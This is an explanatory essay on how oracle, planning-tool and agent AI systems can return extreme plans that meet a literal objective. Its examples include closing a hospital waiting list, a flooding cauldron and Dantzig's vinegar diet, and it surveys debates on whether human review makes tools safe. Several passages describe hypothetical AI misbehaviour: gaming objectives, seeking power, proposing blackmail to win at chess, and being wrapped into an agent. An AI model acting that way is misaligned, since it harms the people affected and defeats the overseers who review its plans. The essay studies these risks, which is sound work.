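# Extreme solutions in the plans and answers of oracle and planning AI

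## What oracles and planning tools do, and what an extreme solution is

An oracle AI is an AI system that only answers questions. A planning AI, often called a tool AI, searches for a plan or design that scores well on a stated objective and reports it without carrying it out. An agent carries out the actions it selects. Around 2012, several writers on AI risk argued about which of these people should build if they could build a machine much more intelligent than themselves. Oracles and planning tools are attractive because a person still has to decide whether to act on what they return.

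A program that searches for the plan with the highest score on a literally stated question may return an extreme plan that the person asking never had in mind and would not want. How much this matters depends on how often the best-scoring plan is extreme and whether the people who read it notice.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. This definition leaves open how the AI works internally. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), an oracle could be a tool that is not agent-like at all, or a rational agent that can act only through its answers.

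Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from oracles in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). As he read them, writers on oracles imagined either a hostile AI "trapped in a box" or an AI carefully designed to want to be helpful. A tool in his sense has no wants. It scores options and displays them. A commenter on *Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012) described a tool more simply, as an oracle whose users ask it for plans. The commenter is right if we consider only the output, and whether tools and oracles differ in their motives is a separate question.

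Suppose a hospital has 6,000 people on its waiting list for surgery. Each month it operates on 500 of them, in order of arrival, and adds 500 more to the list. People on the list will wait another six months on average. The managers could ask an oracle what the average wait will be next year if they open another operating theater. They could ask a planning AI for the cheapest plan that cuts the average wait on the list to three months within a year. They could also give an agent that request, along with access to the booking system.

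The obvious way to reach three months is to operate more. The hospital would have to treat about 667 patients a month for the whole year, a third more than now. That would leave 4,000 people on the list with an average wait of three months, and it would take a lot of extra surgeons. The cheapest plan is to stop adding patients to the list, which takes no extra surgeons. The list then shrinks by 500 a month, the average wait falls to three months halfway through the year, and the list is empty after twelve months. The average leaves out the people turned away in the meantime, because they were never on the list.

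### Karnofsky's loop

Karnofsky's model for a safe tool was Google Maps. It considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route changes the settings and gets another. He had already put the idea into code in May 2011, in an email exchange that Karnofsky and Tallinn published in 2011 as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer, was a supporter of the Singularity Institute, a charity working on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky called his hypothetical program the "Google Maps AGI", AGI being short for artificial general intelligence, a machine that matches or beats people across the board. With plainer names, the program looks like this:

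```
1  objective = interpret(request)
2  for each plan in all_plans:
3      outcome = predict(plan, data)
4      score = objective(outcome)
5      if score > best_score: best_score = score; best_plan = plan
6  report(best_plan)
```

Lines 2 to 5 find the plan p whose predicted outcome has the highest score. In mathematical shorthand, best_plan = argmax over p of objective(predict(p, data)).

Line 1 turns the hospital's sentence into a scoring rule. Karnofsky assumed a function about as good as a human being at working out what the speaker wants. Any person who heard the hospital's request would know that nobody meant "close the list", so a function that good would give closing the list a terrible score. The problem arises when the scoring rule contains only the literal request, which is for the lowest cost subject to an average wait of three months or less.

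Line 2 goes through the available plans one at a time. Karnofsky fixed that set in advance, along with the data in line 3, so the program never collects more. Line 3 predicts what would happen if somebody carried out the plan. Karnofsky pictured this step as human-style prediction running on much better hardware, and thought it was the only part of the program that had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. When he asked Tallinn which function worried him, Tallinn picked prediction.

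Line 4 applies the scoring rule to the prediction. Closing the list meets the target at no cost. Line 5 keeps a plan only if it beats the best one so far, so only the top-scoring plan is left at the end, however narrowly it won and however odd it is.

The hospital's managers see only line 6. The interface Karnofsky had in mind would show more than a bare instruction. It would break the plan into its parts and display predictions for different dates and assumptions, so that the user could examine the plan and ask again.

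Replacing "report" in line 6 with "execute" produces an agent without changing lines 1 to 5. Karnofsky made the same comparison in his 2012 post with a pair of two-step instruction sets. The tool and the agent both begin by calculating which action A would maximize a parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, including other actions with high values of P, while the agent executes A. He argued that programmers can choose the summary wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it, which they can do in nearly all modern software.

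If lines 1 to 5 are identical, the tool and the agent arrive at the same plan. The hospital's tool displays "stop adding patients", and the hospital's agent stops adding them. Karnofsky accepted that a tool could misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he claimed it would have no reason to disguise the mistake, which is a point about line 6. People disagree about how much safer this makes the tool, and about how long anyone would leave line 6 unchanged. Tallinn pointed out that a programmer could leave the tool as it is and wrap a "master function" around it that repeatedly asks for the best next action and performs it. He asked Karnofsky whether that would be a trivial extension, and Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely".

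In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) of the Singularity Institute called the design a "planning Oracle" and thought that the code hid most of the difficulty. He listed four parts that nobody had explained: how the program understands what the user wants, how it models the world, how it finds a plan without examining every possible one, and how it explains the plan to a human.

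Yudkowsky's point about finding the plan means that the loop may not consider every option. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. To find routes, Yudkowsky would have started with A* search, a standard method that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which partial routes to extend first. If that proved too slow, he would have moved to a weighted version, which guarantees only a route within a known factor of the best. A Rubik's Cube is much simpler than a hospital, since anyone can calculate exactly what a sequence of turns will do. By his account, researchers still needed some thirty years to write a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves, and when he wrote, they still couldn't find the shortest solution for every position. On open-ended problems a planner will at best return a good answer, and which one it returns depends partly on the objective and partly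 on which answers its algorithm can easily generate.

So "the best plan" is an idealization, though a limited search isn't necessarily safe. It may miss an extreme plan that is very different from ordinary ones, but it may also find one early because the plan is very simple, as closing a list is.

In 2026 the three kinds of output are often three settings of the same product. A chatbot without access to other software only answers. Coding assistants commonly have a planning mode, in which the program writes out the changes it would make and waits for the user's approval. With permission to edit files and run commands, the same assistant acts. "Oracle" and "agent" therefore describe how a system is set up, and the model inside may be the same. Route planners still only return a route, and much software has always acted without human approval. Yudkowsky's examples in 2012 were dynamic stability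 control in cars, factory robots and high-frequency trading programs.

### Extreme solutions

Edge instantiation is the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to be an extreme one that the person asking did not have in mind. The entry *Edge instantiation*, on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, explains it with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. A person tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, expecting it to add about four buckets of water and then shut down. Instead, the agent floods the whole workplace.

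In the most naive version, the score rises with the amount of water in contact with the inside of the cauldron, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four. The owner anticipates this and forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The agent builds other machines while moving no more than 50 kilograms itself. Those machines build more machines, and the workplace still floods.

She then changes the score so that the agent gets 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 if it doesn't, with no bonus for extra water. The agent still causes a flood. It cannot be completely certain that the cauldron is full and will stay full, so it maximizes the probability of getting the 1. Filling the cauldron once gives a probability of 99.9%. Having copies of the agent keep refilling it, in case one breaks down or something removes the water, gives 99.99%, so the agent chooses that plan.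 *Superintelligence 12*, from the same reading group, summarizes Bostrom's version of this argument, in which an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips always gains more by becoming surer that there are ten than by stopping.

A planning tool would not spill any water itself. But if Karnofsky's loop uses any of these scoring rules and the available plans include one that causes the flood, line 5 will keep that plan, because it compares only scores.

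*Edge instantiation* hypothesizes that maximizing systematically pushes advanced AI toward weird cases. This goes beyond the problem of ambiguous instructions. "Fill the cauldron" is ambiguous, but a program that picked at random among its possible meanings might surprise its owner only now and then. The entry's other example comes from Bill Hibbard, who suggested giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile and training them on pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that the way to get the most smiling faces is to make each face as small as possible, down to the scale of molecules. The score counted faces but had no term for their size, so size went to its minimum. In the hospital's request, the missing quantity is the number of new patients, which goes to zero.

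Bostrom's wider term, perverse instantiation, covers any case in which an AI system satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set the goal. His example is an AI that makes people smile by paralyzing their facial muscles. Wolf-Brenner's *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* adds two more: an AI could reduce maternal mortality by sterilizing all men, or improve schoolchildren's grades by giving them the answers to the next test. Only the sterilization example is also an edge instantiation, because it drives the number of pregnancies to zero, while giving out test answers is ordinary cheating and not an extreme solution.

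Wolf-Brenner, though, mainly objects to the word "intention", and he has a point. People use search programs to find solutions they have not thought of. In its second game against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which it estimated a human player would choose about one time in 10,000. Its designers intended it to win at Go, but they can hardly have intended that move. If every unforeseen route to a goal violates somebody's intentions, then most of what makes these systems useful is perverse. He also thinks that the fault in the smile case lies with a vague goal, just as a sandwich-maker is not to blame for using ham if the guest never mentioned being a vegetarian.

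He proposes that researchers check whether the literature has confused "unintended" with "unanticipated". For a tool that returns plans, a workable way to distinguish them is to ask whether the person would still reject the plan as an answer to what she wanted once she understood it and its effects. She would accept Move 37 but reject closing the waiting list, even though a cynical manager might have anticipated it.

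The obvious response to a bad plan is to forbid it and run the search again. What tends to come back has a name as well. The nearest unblocked strategy is the next extreme solution, which becomes the best one once the user has excluded its predecessor. The machines that built other machines to get around the 50-kilogram rule are an example. The companion entry, *Nearest unblocked strategy*, argues that this will keep happening under three conditions:

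- The program selects plans for their results, so that a similar plan with similar results will do just as well.
- The domain is too rich for anyone to list all the neighbors of the forbidden plan.
- The program has no complete criterion for what people value in that domain.

The problem can disappear if one of its conditions is removed. Tic-tac-toe is so small that a ban on the center square works, because anyone can check that no other square has the same effect. Chess is far too big for that, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep correcting how it judges positions. By contrast, an AI that is told to make people happy but forbidden to use heroin will very likely find another chemical. The entry adds that people behave similarly when they expect no penalty for following only the letter of a law.

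The hospital meets all three conditions. If the managers rule out closing the list, the next-cheapest plan could be to start a second list for people waiting to join the first. If they rule that out too, the hospital can strike off anyone who misses a phone call.

### Five stages

There are five stages between the hospital's request and a closed waiting list at which the plan can arise or somebody can catch it: question, search, report, review and execution. At the question stage (line 1 of the loop), somebody writes "average wait on the list" and forgets the people who are not on it. The search (lines 2 to 5) covers some range of plans, more or less thoroughly, and closing the list ranks highest. The report (line 6) determines what the managers read, which might be the words "stop adding patients" or a page on "referral management" with a falling graph.

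Review happens outside the program, when the managers read the page. They may or may not ask what happens to next year's 6,000 new patients. At the execution stage, clerks close the list as ordered, or software with access to the booking system does it for them.

Most hospital managers would reject this plan at review. They could do so because it fits in one sentence and its victims are easy to picture.

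## Deciding whether a tool that does not act is safe

Suppose the managers miss the problem and approve the plan. The people turned away go without surgery, just as they would have if an agent had closed the list itself. The general argument against trusting a tool merely because it doesn't act has the same shape:

1. The search selects a plan for its predicted results.
2. People who follow the plan produce those results, provided the prediction was right.
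3. An agent that ran the same search and carried out the plan itself would produce them too.
4. The tool is therefore safer than the agent only to the extent that somebody might decline the plan.

Let h be the expected harm from an agent that carries out whatever the search returns, and let c be the share of harmful plans that a reviewer rejects. If the reviewer catches the worst plans as often as the mild ones, the expected harm from the tool is (1 − c) × h. For example, a reviewer who rejects nine in ten harmful plans removes 90% of the expected harm. If the reviewer approves everything, the expected harm is the same as from the agent.

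These four steps don't establish how large h is. If the search returns good plans, the tool and the agent are both useful, though the tool is slower. Concluding that the tool is dangerous requires a further premise, that the plans it finds are likely to be harmful. People who have made the argument since 2008 have defended different parts of it, and it is much stronger for some tasks than for others.

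### From the search to the result

In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that an oracle can cause a perverse instantiation without acting itself, if the user does what it suggests. According to *Superintelligence 15*, he also thought that each type of AI could more or less emulate the others, so they don't differ in what they can ultimately do. He still saw some use in the distinction, because someone who planned to confine a genie (an AI that carries out one command and then waits for the next) might do better to give it less access to the world and ask it for blueprints.

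*Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) responds to people who thought that an oracle would need no goals because it would only answer questions. A person who glances at her watch and says "7:30" doesn't feel that she is pursuing a goal, but she could answer only because she had a highly developed brain, had bought a watch and had learned as a baby to turn her head. An AI likewise has to search an enormous number of possible answers for a useful one, and has to decide what to learn and how to think along the way. Yudkowsky didn't mind what people called this, as long as they accepted that it takes very powerful optimization.

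That may be true of all good answers, but it doesn't establish step 1 for all of them. A program that reports the time chooses its answer for accuracy. It doesn't compare the effects of answering "7:30" and "7:40". The hospital's forecast of next year's average wait is similar, at least if the program scores forecasts only for accuracy. The request for the cheapest plan is different, because Karnofsky's loop scores the expected results of carrying out each plan.

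Yudkowsky's other worry in 2008 does apply to plans. He asked whether the oracle would consider the consequences of its answers and care about them as the questioner does. He compared its users to politicians who can launch nuclear weapons they could never have invented. In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, he listed four missing parts, including a way for the program to explain its plan to a human. A user who gets a poor explanation has little reason to decline, which lowers c.

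Yudkowsky made the case at greatest length in September 2021, in a series of online chats with Richard Ngo about the difficulty of making AI safe. Ngo, an AI researcher and the more optimistic of the two, asked about a system that makes much better plans than any human but "just writes them down for humans to look at". Yudkowsky asked how the system chooses the plans that the humans look at. He imagined a superintelligence that designs nanomachines (machines on the scale of molecules). He saw no obvious difference in safety between letting it send DNA sequences straight to a laboratory that makes proteins and having people read the sequences and retype them into an email.

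He wanted Ngo to stop looking for the danger in the machine's psychology. He had sometimes asked people to picture a broken time machine that has no mind and emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. One such output might be a design for nanomachines that kill the programmers. It is a fact about the world that this design would lead to more paperclips, whether or not anyone wanted them. In his view, a plan is "consequentialist", meaning chosen for its consequences, because of "the work you're trying to do" and not because of the kind of system that does it.

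Ngo then distinguished a planner from an agent. A planner could take a description of a situation, perhaps an imaginary one, and return a plan for reaching some goal there, whereas an agent tries to reach goals in the situation it is actually in. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea of such a planner was coherent and thought it would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He doubted that ordinary training would produce a system that cared only about hypothetical cases. Even if it did, a plan that killed its readers in an imaginary world might kill them in the real one, and anyone could give the planner a description of the real world as its hypothetical. Like Tallinn with his "master function" ten years earlier, he thought it would take about one line of code to turn the planner into an agent.

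Later that year Rohin Shah and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much safer an AI is if it only states plans. Shah, summarizing the debate for an AI alignment newsletter, wrote that Yudkowsky thought such a system might be a small improvement, since "It is the plan itself that is risky". Yudkowsky did not accept that it would be a significant improvement if the plans were powerful enough for humans to save the world with them. If they were too weak to have any inhumanly large effect, he added, the AI might as well be a rock. Shah thought that stating plans without executing them does help, because the AI has to be more intelligent before disaster becomes possible. Its plan must be so complicated that the people carrying it out don't realize where it leads.

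The two were thinking about an enormous task. Yudkowsky expects that the first people to build AGI will have to use it to stop everyone else from building a version that destroys the world. His example, which he says he doesn't plan to carry out, is to build self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip on which most AI runs. The design would take megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, and he points out that no human could check the purpose of every instruction. For that task, c is close to zero and he is right that the tool offers little protection. Shortening a waiting list doesn't require a plan like that, and Shah's point matters a lot for such a task.

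Step 4 is also a little too strong. An agent keeps choosing actions as events unfold, so it can work around obstacles, which may include people trying to stop it. A written plan can't adapt this way, so if the hospital's surgeons refuse to cooperate with the closed list, the managers have to ask the tool what to do next, and by then they have heard from the surgeons. The written plan loses this advantage if the managers start consulting the tool every few minutes and doing whatever it says.

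### Why a plan that works might do harm

*What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* tries to supply the missing premise about harm. The blogger Raemon wrote it after reading the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky. It paraphrases a conversation he had with John Wentworth, who also works on alignment. Wentworth asks him to imagine a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work.

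Most possible plans don't work at all. The ones that might work mostly involve gathering resources and pursuing the goal flexibly, because this is a fairly simple method that helps with almost any goal. Most ways of gathering resources conflict with what people value. Wentworth's explanation is that specifying "pursue the goal effectively" takes few bits and specifying human values takes a great many, so few of the effective plans will respect those values. He thinks people badly underestimate how many unreasonable plans there are when they imagine asking an oracle for 100 plans, since they tend to suppose that perhaps half will be reasonable.

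Up to this point, Raemon hasn't mentioned an AI that decides or does anything. He thinks the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, and that people go wrong by locating it in "the AI-who's-deciding/doing things". Reading the plans and throwing out the unfriendly ones may not solve it, he says, because the reader may be unable to tell which ones are unfriendly and may have to get through a great many before reaching a good one. He isn't sure that training the oracle to produce only reasonable-seeming plans would help, since it might learn to produce bad plans that look reasonable.

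The plan to close the hospital's list gathers no resources and gives nobody any power. It is harmful only because of what the objective leaves out. Wentworth's reasoning is about ambitious goals, where more money, computers and influence nearly always improve the odds. A search can therefore return a harmful plan for an easy goal or a hard one, but only hard goals favor plans that collect power.

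Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, makes a similar claim that does not involve a search. He claims that a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve some extremely ambitious technological goal would very probably be catastrophic to carry out, even though nobody with bad intentions wrote it.

Critics reply that real systems don't pick plans that way, because programmers decide what a search covers and a language model begins with plans like those that people write. Suppose, for illustration, that for every harmless plan that works there are 999 harmful ones. A random pick from the working plans is harmful 99.9% of the time. But a system that is 10,000 times as likely to propose the harmless plan as any given harmful one returns the harmless plan in 10,000 cases out of 10,999, or about 91% of the time. The 999 and the 10,000 are invented, and nobody has measured either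 number for any real task. Counting plans is therefore not enough to judge whether a system is safe without some knowledge of which plans it tends to produce.

The defenders have a good answer for very hard tasks. Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky that a planner might be safer if it could give only a short, high-level description of its plan. Yudkowsky replied that he could write a very safe program of that kind, which prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" He measures the danger by how hard a system has to work to find its plan. If a brief and familiar plan would do the job, he asked, why hadn't people already thought of it? When all the familiar plans fail, the system has to search among less familiar ones, and in my example none of the plans that remain are harmless, so the factor of 10,000 in favor of harmless plans no longer helps.

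That answer doesn't apply to the waiting list, because many familiar plans would shorten it, including weekend operations and sending some patients to other hospitals.

### Nine tasks, from chess to the galaxy

In the comments under the dialogue, Ngo suggested going through it and replacing "cure cancer" with each of nine goals in turn: win a chess game against a grandmaster, write a Shakespeare-level poem, solve the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem about prime numbers), found a billion-dollar company, cure cancer, found a ten-trillion-dollar company, take over the USA, solve the alignment problem, and take over the galaxy.

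He thought the argument clearly failed for chess, very likely failed for the poem and probably failed for the Riemann hypothesis. He accepted it for the galaxy for the sake of discussion. But all nine versions have the same structure, so if the argument fails for chess, a defender has to explain what makes curing cancer different, which Wentworth and Raemon hadn't done.

A chess program searches through possible moves and chooses the one with the best predicted result, so step 1 holds. But that result is a position on a board. One commenter noted that a person told to win at chess would buy a copy of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, instead of learning the game. Stockfish has no such option, because its programmers could describe the whole game and gave it only legal moves.

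Another commenter gave an example of what happens when the options are wider. An oracle asked for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster might tell the user to ask him how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realizes that his opponent knows about his affair, and he loses as gracefully as he can. The oracle can find this plan because its search is no longer limited to moves on the board, even though chess itself is no harder.

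Ngo didn't find examples of this kind very persuasive. He said that a highly intelligent AI that pursues goals forcefully will probably do undesirable things whatever the task, so showing that it would do them when playing chess proves little. He wanted to know how much the first AI able to do each task would need to pursue goals. Evolution shaped humans to survive and compete, and did very little to make them good at abstract thought, which is why chess programs beat them so easily. Ngo hoped that the first systems to beat us at science might likewise be far better at science than at taking over the world. He expected this gap to stop helping once systems became so capable that they could take over even though it wasn't their strength.

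Ngo asks about the system that finds the plan, while steps 1 to 4 are about the plan itself. A system with no ambitions of its own can still return a terrible plan if it is given a bad objective. So even if Ngo's hope comes true, the hospital can still end up with a closed list.

The most useful suggestion in the thread was that safety depends on how easy the task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, while founding a billion-dollar company is hard and involves customers, rivals, banks and governments. Ngo said this made sense, except that he saw no reason to draw the line at one level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Another commenter admitted that nobody knows the threshold, but offered an example that ought to be above it. A narrow program might make a billion dollars by trading shares, but one that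 had to build a real product and win customers from established rivals would need to outwit other people, which isn't far from being able to outwit its owners.

Somebody else proposed an easier way to reach the billion dollars, which was to start a modest software company, then destabilize the government and cause hyperinflation. This would meet the objective because it specified a number of dollars but not what they could buy. The plan is another example of edge instantiation, which can happen here because a company's valuation depends on many things outside the company, including the currency, which has no effect on a chess position.

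### Proofs that a machine can check

In the 2021 debate Yudkowsky had already made a large concession about one isolated task. He supposed that a machine-readable proof of a single theorem just out of human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory, would somehow save the world. He thought there would then be a plausible though uncertain way to get the proof. Researchers could build a "shallow mind" that memorizes a vast number of patterns in proofs by practicing against itself, and combine it with a very deep search. It might never understand mathematics as deeply as people do. He said he would switch to that line of research at once if any theorem could do so much good, but he didn't think one could.

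Yudkowsky considered an AI that does science more dangerous than one that proves theorems. Ngo guessed one of the reasons, which is that people have to read and judge a scientific answer, whereas a computer can check a proof. Yudkowsky added that a scientific AI has to model the real world to form hypotheses about it. Usually it also has to design experiments, which is already planning because it involves searching for arrangements with particular effects. He thought an AI that only analyzes data from a particle collider it neither built nor ran would be more dangerous than one that does mathematics and perhaps less dangerous than one that runs its own experiments.

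Ngo thought a system could do a little reasoning about its effects on the world. Yudkowsky thought the amount mattered less than the abilities needed to do it at all. By analogy, making a single mRNA vaccine in the 16th century would have been nearly as hard as making millions.

One of Ngo's nine tasks is no longer speculative. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with Claude, the company's AI model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge worked with Claude for about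 six weeks. He steered it toward certain approaches at first, but by the end it had far surpassed him. He doesn't yet understand all the arguments.

A 17-million-line proof is an extreme solution, but its length and strangeness do no harm. The mathematicians wanted only a valid proof of one exact statement, so the search had nothing else they cared about to sacrifice. According to Techno-Science, the checkers confirmed that the statement in the files matched Riemann's and that the proof used no extra unproven assumptions. A 17-million-line plan for the hospital could do harm, because nobody can write down everything the hospital wants in a form that a program can check.

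The proof supports Ngo's guess that people could get this result safely, at least as far as the output is concerned. It gives less support to his hope that the first system to manage it would be weak at everything else, because Claude is a general-purpose language model, unlike the narrow prover Yudkowsky had in mind. People also use Claude for programming, business advice and many other tasks that involve the outside world, and it can produce a harmful business plan even though its proof was harmless.

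### Drexler's bounded services

If isolated tasks are safer, one response is to divide entangled tasks into nearly isolated pieces. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that many separate AI services, each with a bounded task, can provide everything people would want from a superintelligence. Nobody would need to build a system that searches over all possible plans for the one with the best effect on the world.

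His main example is engineering design. Some AI systems develop general-purpose algorithms, and others use these to build design software. People then screen the software's designs and compare them with rival designs, with help from other AI systems. Developers select each component for how well it does its own job. This selection also tends to remove anything a component does outside that job, because the extra activity wastes time and computing power. No component has the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world.

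Drexler also discusses curing cancer. Nate Soares had warned in an earlier paper that a superintelligence given this task might steal resources, cover the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler finds it hard to imagine developers treating cancer research as one task for one system. In practice, the research involves developing techniques, modeling cells, running experiments, allocating money, managing projects and treating patients. Several of these already require human oversight for ethical and legal reasons. He thinks AI could speed up all of them without anyone having to define human welfare.

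This works well against step 1 for the individual services. Suppose the hospital buys one service that forecasts new referrals and another that schedules operations. Like Stockfish, which can choose only chess moves, the scheduler can choose only the order of the operations and the rooms, so it can't close the list.

But neither service can decide whether the hospital should hire surgeons, open another theater or send patients elsewhere. Either the managers or another service must put the pieces together into a plan. If the managers do it, the search for a plan is only as thorough as they are. If another service does it, that service compares whole plans by their results, and step 1 applies to it in full. Using a service for this is a realistic possibility, since Drexler includes project management and resource allocation among the jobs that AI could automate.

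He still expects people to keep making the large decisions. He argues that a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options, and that strategic choices seldom have to be made in seconds. He concedes that human oversight isn't enough to prevent "enormous problems", because systems that give people what they think they want can still do damage. His examples are news that spreads whether or not it is true and food that stimulates the appetite whether or not it is healthy.

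Yudkowsky doubted that the hardest tasks can be separated this way. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, seemed safe enough to him. He thought its successor could design nanomachines just as safely if that took only the same sort of thinking, but he didn't believe it did. He also argued that abilities are hard to keep separate. For example, a system trained to drive red cars well will be very close to driving blue ones, whether or not you wanted that.

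In Drexler's contrasting example, a translation system may need to know a great deal about the world to translate well, but it still only translates. Both he and Yudkowsky could be right, because Yudkowsky is describing what a system could do if something directed it to another task, while Drexler is describing what it does as long as people keep it to its original task. The safety Drexler describes therefore depends on nobody giving the translator a different task, and a user can give a general-purpose model a new task in one sentence.

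### Where the argument depends on the task

According to Step 1, the search selects plans for their results. This is alarming only when those results are in the outside world, so how much the step should worry us depends on entanglement. It doesn't depend on difficulty, because a chess search affects only the board whether it looks for a mate in two or a mate in twenty.

Step 2, that people who follow the plan get the predicted results, also depends on entanglement, but here more entanglement makes the step less likely to hold. A legal chess move has exactly the effect the program calculated, while a hospital plan may fail because the staff resign or the neighboring hospital closes its own list. The plan may then miss its target and still do harm that nobody predicted.

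Step 3 compares a tool and an agent that use the same search. The comparison is the same for every task until the agent starts to adapt to events.

In step 4, the chance that somebody declines depends mainly on how hard the plan was to find. People can judge a plan they might have thought of themselves, but if it took far more searching than they could ever do, they need a program to check it for them, as Lean checked the proof.

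The added premise that the plan is likely to be harmful holds only if the task is entangled with people, since otherwise the plan has nobody to harm. When such a task is easy, the harm comes from whatever the objective left out. Difficulty adds to the danger, because familiar plans no longer work on a very hard task and gathering power becomes useful.

The hospital's request is easy and thoroughly entangled. The managers would have a better chance of avoiding a closed waiting list if they had asked about everyone who needs surgery, not just those already on it.

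## Writing the question: how a literal objective produces an extreme answer

Questions that leave out something important caused trouble long before AI. In the early 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig let a computer choose his meals after his doctor told him to lose weight. He had earlier invented the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, problems in which the score and every requirement are sums of quantities multiplied by fixed numbers. As Dantzig recalled in *The Diet Problem* (1990), he wanted to stop feeling hungry, so he asked for the most filling diet with under 1,500 calories a day. He measured fullness by the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. The computer, an IBM 701 at the RAND Corporation, had data on more than 500 foods.

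Dantzig's wife Anne thought the first diet was "a bit weird but conceivable", until he added that it also called for 500 gallons of vinegar. His data source listed vinegar as a weak acid containing no water, so all of it counted as solid food. He decided that vinegar wasn't a food and removed it.

The next day's diet called for 200 bouillon cubes. Dantzig tried four in a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit the drink out. He phoned his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, and the doctor said they didn't need one, because most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig then capped the cubes at three a day. He said this was how upper bounds on variables first came into linear programming.

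The computer's next menu included two pounds of bran a day. Anne doubted that he would make it to the hospital if he ate that much, so he capped the bran as well. The menu after that was almost the same, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead of the bran. Anne had had enough, so she took some good ideas from the computer's menus and put him on her own diet. He lost 22 pounds.

The vinegar came from a wrong number in the data, and such errors get worse the harder a program searches. The bouillon cubes came up because they are nearly all dry weight and the question set no limit on salt, so no data error was needed. Once Dantzig had capped the bran, molasses was the nearest unblocked strategy.

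### Why the best answer is in a corner

Linear programs typically produce diets like these, and a graph with the amount of one food along the bottom and the amount of another up the side shows why. Each requirement, such as 2,000 calories, is a straight line on the graph, with the acceptable diets on one side. The diets that meet every requirement form a region with straight edges and sharp corners, called the feasible region. Diets that cost the same also lie on a straight line, and lowering the cost slides that line across the graph. The last part of the region it touches is a corner, or sometimes a whole edge with a corner at its end. So if a cheapest diet exists, at least one corner is a cheapest diet. The simplex method moves from corner to corner until it can't lower the cost any further.

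The same reasoning limits how many foods the answer contains. With n foods, a corner is a point where n of the limits are binding, meaning that the diet meets them exactly. Each food has one unstated limit, which is that its amount can't be negative. If the question includes m other requirements, at least n − m of the binding limits must be unstated ones, and the amounts of those foods are zero. The answer therefore contains at most m foods.

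In 1945 the economist George Stigler published a search for the cheapest diet that met nine nutritional requirements, using a list of 77 foods. A corner solution to his problem has at most nine foods. Stigler's answer had five: wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and 285 pounds of dried navy beans a year. He used a shortcut to find this diet, which cost $39.93 a year in 1939 prices. In 1947 nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days applying the simplex method to his data, and found a true minimum of $39.69.

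A smaller case is easy to check by hand. Suppose somebody needs at least 2,000 calories and 50 grams of protein a day, as cheaply as possible, from three foods:

| One unit of | Cost | Calories | Protein (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flour | 0.10 | 360 | 10 |
| Lard | 0.20 | 900 | 0 |
| Mixed meals | 1.00 | 200 | 15 |

Flour is by far the cheapest source of protein. Five units supply all 50 grams, along with 1,800 calories. Lard is the cheapest source of calories, so the remaining 200 come from 200/900 = 0.22 units of lard. The total cost is 0.54. The diet meets the two requirements with two foods and contains no meals. The price of a meal would have to fall from 1.00 to about 0.07 before the cheapest diet included any.

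Someone who finds this diet unappealing might cap flour at 3 units, and then perhaps cap lard too:

| Limits | Flour | Lard | Meals | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Flour at most 3 | 3 | 0.73 | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| Flour at most 3, lard at most 0.3 | 3 | 0.30 | 3.25 | 3.61 |

With flour capped, the answer uses exactly 3 units of it. Meals supply the other 20 grams of protein, and lard more than triples to cover the missing calories. The person gets less flour, as she wanted, but a third of her calories now come from lard. The second cap fixes that, and the last diet looks edible, but two of its three amounts are just the caps she chose.

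The same thing happens in the NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem*, a tutorial example with corn, milk and bread and a maximum of 10 servings of each. The cheapest diet is 10 servings of milk, 10 of bread and 1.94 of corn.

Capping one quantity after another eventually works if the list of foods is finite and someone is willing to keep going. Dantzig's list had more than 500 foods, and Anne lost patience after four menus.

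### Russell's general statement, and when it fails

Most real objectives aren't linear, but something similar happens with many of them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell writes in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when a system optimizes a function of n variables and the objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. In Dantzig's model, salt was one of the remaining variables.

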